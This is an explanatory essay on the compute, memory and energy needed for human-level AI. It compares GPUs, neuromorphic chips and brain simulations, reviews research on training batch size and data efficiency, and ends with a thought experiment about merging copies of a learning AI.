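Byrnes doesn't think a machine needs a byte for every synapse. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he first assumed that an adult's learned knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes. A gaming graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could go through it all 100 times a second, which he thought was very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

He also doubts that people consult their whole memory for each thought. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks what it reminds him of. Bob has no idea until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in school, and then he sees the likeness immediately. If his brain had compared the painting with everything he remembered, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Most memories seem to stay inactive until a cue prompts them, so a machine might have to read only a small part of its memory at a time.

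Byrnes's later limit of 100 gigabytes weakens the case for a single card. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it couldn't hold that much, and it could read that much only ten times a second. Five cards or one B200 could hold it. Byrnes still stands by his original probabilities, and 100 gigabytes is an upper limit rather than his best guess.

The estimates of one GPU and a thousand differ almost entirely because Byrnes puts the memory needed at 10¹¹ bytes and Cannell puts it at 10¹⁴. A human-level machine would have no serious memory bottleneck if Byrnes is right, but if Cannell is right, it would have one on any computer that keeps its memory separate from its processors.

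Electricity is not the main expense under either position. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 875 kilowatts needed to run one copy cost about $88 an hour, while renting the chips costs $2,500. Byrnes has remarked that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less to run than his local minimum wage. Energy matters much more in a robot, which has to carry its own supply.

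### What brain-like chips do well

In most neuromorphic chips, artificial neurons with their own memory send each other spikes and compute only when a spike arrives. Few large machines of this kind exist. Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (2023) describes SpiNNaker, a machine in Manchester with a million processor cores. It also describes plans by Intel and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States for a billion-neuron machine based on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which has up to a million neurons.

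James Aimone, who works on neuromorphic computing at Sandia, expected the new machine to use 200 watts for some calculations that would take the most efficient supercomputers 20 kilowatts. But Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told Physics Today that such machines had shown an advantage on only a handful of problems, and not yet on the hundreds of others people use supercomputers for.

Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, gives a theoretical account of which problems those are. He imagines an ideal neuromorphic machine with separate hardware for each neuron and synapse. Its running time depends on the depth of the computation, because no operation has to wait for a free processor. But the machine has to be as large as the computation, unless the same neurons can be reused in later steps. A conventional computer needs only more memory to hold a larger network, while this machine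 needs more processing hardware as well.

The main difference is in energy. A conventional computer uses energy for every operation, whether or not the result is new, so its energy use grows with the total work. A neuromorphic machine uses energy mostly when something changes. Aimone estimates its energy use in one time step as:

E = aN + f(bN + cS + dℓS)

N is the number of neurons, S the number of synapses, f the average firing rate and ℓ the average distance a spike travels. The constants a, b, c and d depend on the hardware and give the energy needed to update a neuron, produce a spike, apply a synapse's strength and carry a spike one unit of distance. Every term except the first shrinks when neurons fire less, and the last term usually dominates, so such a machine should have short connections and neurons that rarely fire.

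One suitable problem is simulating heat flow in a solid object by dividing it into small cells and repeatedly updating each cell's temperature from its neighbours' until the temperatures settle. A conventional program uses as much energy on the last round of updates as on the first. On an ideal neuromorphic machine, cells that have stopped changing send no spikes, so the energy per round falls towards zero. Aimone also expects advantages for exploring large networks of links and for random sampling. Sandia has some evidence for the advantage in random sampling, since its Loihi system simulated the spread of radiation through materials almost as fast as a conventional processor and with far less energy.

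The networks behind current AI are poorly suited to neuromorphic hardware. In a dense layer, every input neuron connects to every output neuron, and nearly all the signals change with each new input. Energy use therefore grows with the number of connections on both conventional and neuromorphic machines, and a neuromorphic machine also needs a physical synapse for each parameter. Aimone concludes that neuromorphic hardware probably has no theoretical advantage that applies to all algorithms. Its worst-case energy use is about the same as a conventional computer's normal energy use.

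In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about learning from the brain. They point out that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a dense accelerator, but only linearly in biology. Aimone's analysis suggests that new hardware alone won't close this gap. The brain's energy use grows slowly because each neuron connects to only a limited number of others and most are silent. Engineers would need networks that share these properties and still work as well as dense ones.

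### Results on real workloads

In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. The model's design replaces most multiplications with additions, and they found that reducing the precision of its numbers to suit the chip did not make it less accurate. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size on a small Nvidia GPU made for portable devices, using about half the energy. The two chips ran different kinds of model, so some of the advantage may come from the model's design rather than the chip. A network with one parameter for every synapse in the human brain would be about 270,000 times larger.

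IBM's NorthPole chip keeps all of a network's parameters beside its arithmetic units, though it doesn't use spikes. In 2023, IBM reported that, when running the ResNet-50 network, the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. A year later, 16 NorthPole cards running a language model with 3 billion parameters produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. IBM calculated that the cards were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU closest to them in response time.

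That comparison favours NorthPole because a GPU that has to answer very quickly can't process requests in large batches. At two operations per parameter, NorthPole performed about 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, less than a fifth of what an H100 can do at full speed. A newer GPU with enough users could therefore do the same work with less energy, though each user would wait longer.

Memory beside the arithmetic units also takes up a lot of room. A NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes. Even at half a byte per parameter, a network of 10¹⁴ parameters would need over 220,000 chips, which would draw about 9 megawatts at 42 watts each. The chips could serve a very large number of users, but using them to run a single brain-sized mind would be even more expensive than using GPUs.

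Spiking machines have a similar problem. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. A machine with 10¹⁴ synapses would need nearly 800 times as many chips and up to 2 megawatts, compared with 875 kilowatts for the 1,250 H100s. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than biological ones, so the larger machine would need less power if it ran at the brain's speed. But today's chips would still need far more than 20 watts to run a brain-sized network.

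### Simulations of whole brains

The largest simulations of real neurons run on ordinary supercomputers, even though this task should suit brain-like hardware best. In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

A human brain has almost 4,000 times as many synapses. If simulation time grew in proportion, one second of its activity in the same detail would take about 34 hours. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, so if the simulation used the whole machine, one simulated year of a human brain would take about as much energy as the United States uses in a year. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate orders of magnitude higher, based on the energy use of a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain.

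Simpler neurons make a human-sized simulation feasible. In 2024, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, at best about 65 times slower than real time. They found that communication and memory access, rather than arithmetic, limited the speed. This fits Cannell's view that a large network mostly needs memory and communication, at least when a program simulates the brain spike by spike.

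These simulations are weak evidence of how much computation and energy it takes to match what a brain can do. Copying a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing its job, as Byrnes's calculator example shows. The energy figures are for a very demanding way of reproducing brain activity, and no one has shown that a simulated cortex can learn or solve problems like a living one.

### Cheaper operations, but not fewer

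Better hardware doesn't change how many operations or examples a given method needs. If Grok 4 had been trained in the same way on chips that use a hundredth of the H100's energy, the electricity bill would have been much lower, but the training would still have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and just as much text.

A spiking chip skips the operations that a dense network would waste on silent neurons. But it can skip them only because the network is sparse, and a conventional processor could skip many of them too, though less efficiently. For example, Christian Mayr, one of the engineers behind SpiNNaker's successor, says that only 2% or 3% of each video frame is new. Any computer could save work by processing only the changes, if researchers had a network that performed well that way.

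Hardware may still indirectly affect which methods researchers discover. GPUs work best when thousands of units follow the same instruction, and Aimone suggests that AI researchers have shaped their algorithms to fit. A method with irregular, sparse connections that changed its parameters after every experience would run very slowly on a GPU, so researchers might abandon it before testing it at a useful size. Brain-like chips could make such experiments practical, but no result from these chips has yet shown whether the methods would learn from fewer examples.

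## Whether training on many examples at once wastes data

A GPU cluster and a brain both work in parallel. But a brain applies all its synapses to one stream of experience, while developers spread training over thousands of chips mainly by giving each chip different examples. Each chip uses its own examples to calculate how the parameters should change, and the network makes one update after the chips combine their results. A large language model can therefore process 16 million tokens, an eighth of what a child hears by the age of twelve, before any of its parameters change.

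A model trained on 15 trillion tokens in batches of about 16 million tokens makes about 940,000 updates. If a child's brain changed its synapses once every waking second until the age of twelve, it would make about 200 times as many updates, from 100,000 times less text. Perhaps the model needs so much more text because it updates less often.

### Why larger batches bring diminishing returns

An example's gradient is the direction in which backpropagation would change the parameters to reduce the error on that example. Different examples have different gradients, and the ideal update would follow their average over all possible text. A batch gives a noisy estimate of that average, and quadrupling the batch halves the estimate's typical error.

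McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this noise slows training. They defined a noise scale, which in its simple form is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If a noiseless update would reduce the error by ΔL_max, the best update from a batch of B examples reduces it by:

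ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + noise scale/B)

If the noise scale is 1,000 examples, a batch of 100 achieves 9% of the possible improvement per update, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples makes each update 5.5 times as useful, but the next tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

Adding up the updates of a whole training run gives a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given performance:

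(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest updates that could be enough, however many examples each one uses. E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough, however many updates the network makes. McCandlish and colleagues call E_min/S_min the critical batch size, B_crit. Since E is B times S, we can rearrange the formula to show the cost of any batch size:

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

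S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size | Examples needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the critical size | 1.1 × E_min | 11 × S_min |
| the critical size | 2 × E_min | 2 × S_min |
| 10 times the critical size | 11 × E_min | 1.1 × S_min |
| 100 times the critical size | 101 × E_min | 1.01 × S_min |

The derivation simplifies how the error depends on the parameters, but the curve fitted most of the researchers' training runs, on tasks from recognising digits to playing video games. The critical size ranged from 20 examples for a small image network to, by their estimate, over 10 million for a program playing the team game *Dota 2*. In a harder task, a single example usually gives less information about how to adjust the parameters, so developers can process many examples together with little waste, but a network that learns this way also needs more of them.

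### Why the critical size grows

Early in training, a network learns much the same things from almost any text, such as which words are common. The gradients from different examples point in similar directions, so a small batch is enough to estimate their average. Once the network has learned what most examples have in common, the average gradient shrinks, but the gradients of individual examples still differ about as much as before. These differences are now larger relative to the average, so estimating it accurately takes a larger batch. In McCandlish and colleagues' experiments, the critical batch size typically rose at least tenfold during a training run.

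Developers can avoid much of the early waste by starting with small batches and increasing their size during training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which trained open models for searching the web, doubled the batch size three times, from 262,144 to 2,097,152 tokens. According to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024), many language model developers do something similar, including Meta for the largest version of Llama 3.

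### Critical sizes for language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical size for 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open language models. They took copies saved at different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that raised the error by no more than 0.01 compared with smaller ones. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. This definition is stricter than the one in the formula, where a run at the critical size needs twice the minimum data.

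The noise scale underestimated these measurements by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor guide for language models. One reason may be that its derivation assumes a simple optimizer, while developers mostly use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) that Adam allows much larger batches than the simple method before returns diminish.

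Merrill and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three ways, each time on 608 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final phase. Its final error was 2.5486 with batches of 4 million tokens and 2.5506 with batches of 17 million. By the refitted version of Hoffmann's scaling formula, training on about 6% more text would reduce error by this much, but the difference could be chance. A third model started with the small batch size and doubled it twice. It reached the lowest error, 2.5433, with 43% fewer updates than the small-batch model. The small-batch model had about 2% less error than the large-batch model when predicting the right answers to standard test questions.

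The critical size also depends on how much text there is. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* describes experiments with transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, in which the critical size rose as the network and its training data grew together. Most of the rise came from the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted law, in tokens:

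critical batch = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 15 trillion tokens, the law predicts a critical batch size of 36 million tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. With that value, McCandlish's formula implies that training with batches of 16 million tokens takes about 1.45 times the minimum data.

### Training on one sequence at a time

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with batches ranging from 4,096 sequences down to one. Earlier researchers had often found that small batches made training unstable or less effective. Marek and colleagues traced much of this to a setting in the Adam optimizer.

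Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradients and uses it to scale each update. With a common decay rate of 0.95, a gradient's weight in the average halves about every 14 updates. Those updates cover about 7,000 sequences with a batch of 512 but only 14 with a batch of one, so the average becomes very noisy. To cover the same amount of text, a batch of one needs a decay rate equal to the 512th root of 0.95, or about 0.9999.

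With this correction, training was stable with a batch of one sequence. A network with 30 million parameters, trained on 600 million tokens, did worse as the batch grew. The largest batch held about 2 million tokens, which allowed fewer than 300 updates. A network with 124 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens, reached about the same error with a batch of one as with 512. A network with 1.3 billion parameters did better with a batch of one than with 512, but the researchers had not tuned the settings for the larger batch. So a network that trains on one sequence at a time learns about as much from its text as a well-tuned network with a moderate batch.

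*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batch sizes within the usual range, using 10.4 billion training tokens. The lowest error at each batch size varied by 0.001 between about 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 with 2 million included. By the refitted scaling formula, training on about 2% more text would reduce the error by 0.004.

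In McCandlish's formula, a smaller batch always saves at least a little data. But Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, analysed hundreds of training runs and found a best batch size that grows with the amount of text:

best batch = 0.667 × (training tokens)^0.566

This gives a best batch size of about 19 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion, again by extrapolation, and about 26,000 for the 130 million tokens a child hears. Choosing the wrong size within a fourfold range around the best one wastes at most 5% of the compute. Work by Marek and colleagues casts doubt on whether very small batches are worse. They repeated an earlier experiment that had found a similar result, and the disadvantage of batches of 16 and 32 disappeared once they corrected Adam's running average. Either way, these results don't suggest that smaller batches would greatly reduce the data needed for a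 long training run.

### When the network rereads its text

Small batches help more when text is scarce and the network has to train on it repeatedly. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, tuning the number of passes and the other main settings for each batch size. The lowest error was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences (2 million tokens) and 2.977 with batches of 64, but it rose again with even smaller batches. According to the refitted scaling formula, the improvement is equivalent to having roughly 1.5 times as much text, although the formula comes from experiments on different text.

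Min thinks the noise in small batches helps by making overfitting less likely. Other changes can partly replace it. When Min rearranged the documents into new sequences on every pass and limited the growth of the parameters that represent words, results improved at both batch sizes. The advantage of the smaller batch fell from 0.147 to 0.084, which is equivalent to about 1.3 times as much text. Kim and colleagues had already chosen a small batch for their ensembles, so the gain from small batches can't simply be added to the gain from their method.

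The disadvantage of small batches is that training takes longer. Extra chips can share the work on the same examples, which is closer to how a brain is parallel, but this speeds up each update only up to a point. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained in small batches on 10 trillion tokens of text, could take over 20 years to learn nearly all it could from rereading the text.

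### How much of the gap this leaves

Real models make hundreds of thousands of updates during training, far more than they would if batch size alone made them need 10,000 times more data than necessary. By McCandlish's formula, that much waste would require batches about 10,000 times the critical size. With a critical size of 36 million tokens, each batch would hold 360 billion tokens, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would make only about 40 updates.

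The loss is small because a batch of 16 million tokens is only about a millionth of such a run's 15 trillion. The network processes each example without only what it could have learned from the rest of that batch. If a network were trained only on what a child hears, the same batch would be an eighth of the text, and the network would be updated eight times per pass. Such a network needs small batches, which are easy to use, but networks trained with them still learn far less than a child.

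These experiments vary the batch size but not the learning rule. E_min is the least data a network needs when it learns by backpropagation, and a brain that learns differently might have a much lower minimum. Even with a batch of one, a network usually changes only slightly after each example, while a person can remember a single event for life. Slower, more serial training would therefore close little of the gap, but a learning rule that let networks learn more from each example could close more of it.

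### Ten copies of one mind

A comment on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* led Byrnes to a related thought experiment about an AI that learns as the brain does. Suppose engineers train one to the level of an eight-year-old and make ten identical copies. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in a virtual world, and so on. Could the engineers then combine what the copies learned into one mind that is as capable as if it had done all ten things in turn?

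The answer affects how long training would take. Byrnes had assumed in the post that each mind has to learn from one stream, so engineers could shorten a 30-year upbringing only by running the mind faster. He noted that AlphaStar's training used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, a lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than the 30-year upbringing, if the new algorithm were as easy to run in parallel. Faster computing would not help if the AI had to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot, which can't be sped up. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because videos, books and virtual worlds can supply most of the experience.

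He expected machine-learning researchers to say that merging obviously works, and biologists to say that brains never evolved to do it. He was cautiously optimistic that it would work if the copies learned different enough subjects and merged often enough, though some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponents. The commenter replied that animals can't split and merge, so their failure to do so isn't evidence about whether their learning algorithm would allow it. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but did not know whether it could cut 30 years to 15, or to two.

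If the copies merge after every update, they amount to one learner with a batch ten times larger, which is how developers already train networks. If each copy's batch is a hundredth of the noise scale, McCandlish's formula implies that ten copies make roughly 9.2 times as much progress per update as one copy, so an hour of study by all ten would be worth about nine hours by one. If each copy's batch equals the noise scale, they make only about 1.8 times as much progress, so an hour by all ten would be worth less than two hours by one.

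Merging copies of a network that have trained separately for an hour is harder, because each copy has made many updates that the others lack. Two methods, LocalSGD and DiLoCo, train copies separately and merge them at intervals. Min tried both as a way to keep the benefits of small batches while using many chips, and found no clear or consistent improvement. Min was testing whether merging reduces overfitting, however, so the result doesn't show whether merging can combine different skills.

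Developers have merged networks successfully in some cases. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging four checkpoints, or copies saved during training, to make the final pre-trained version of a language model. But these checkpoints were stages of one model's training, not copies that had studied different subjects. Distillation can also combine networks, but the ones Kim and colleagues combined this way had all trained on the same text. Byrnes treats copies teaching one another as a separate case, and expects this to add little when an AI can already learn from textbooks and lectures.

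Merging what the ten copies learned, even perfectly, would save time but wouldn't reduce the amount of experience needed. Together, the copies would still have used ten hours of material, as much as one mind studying alone.
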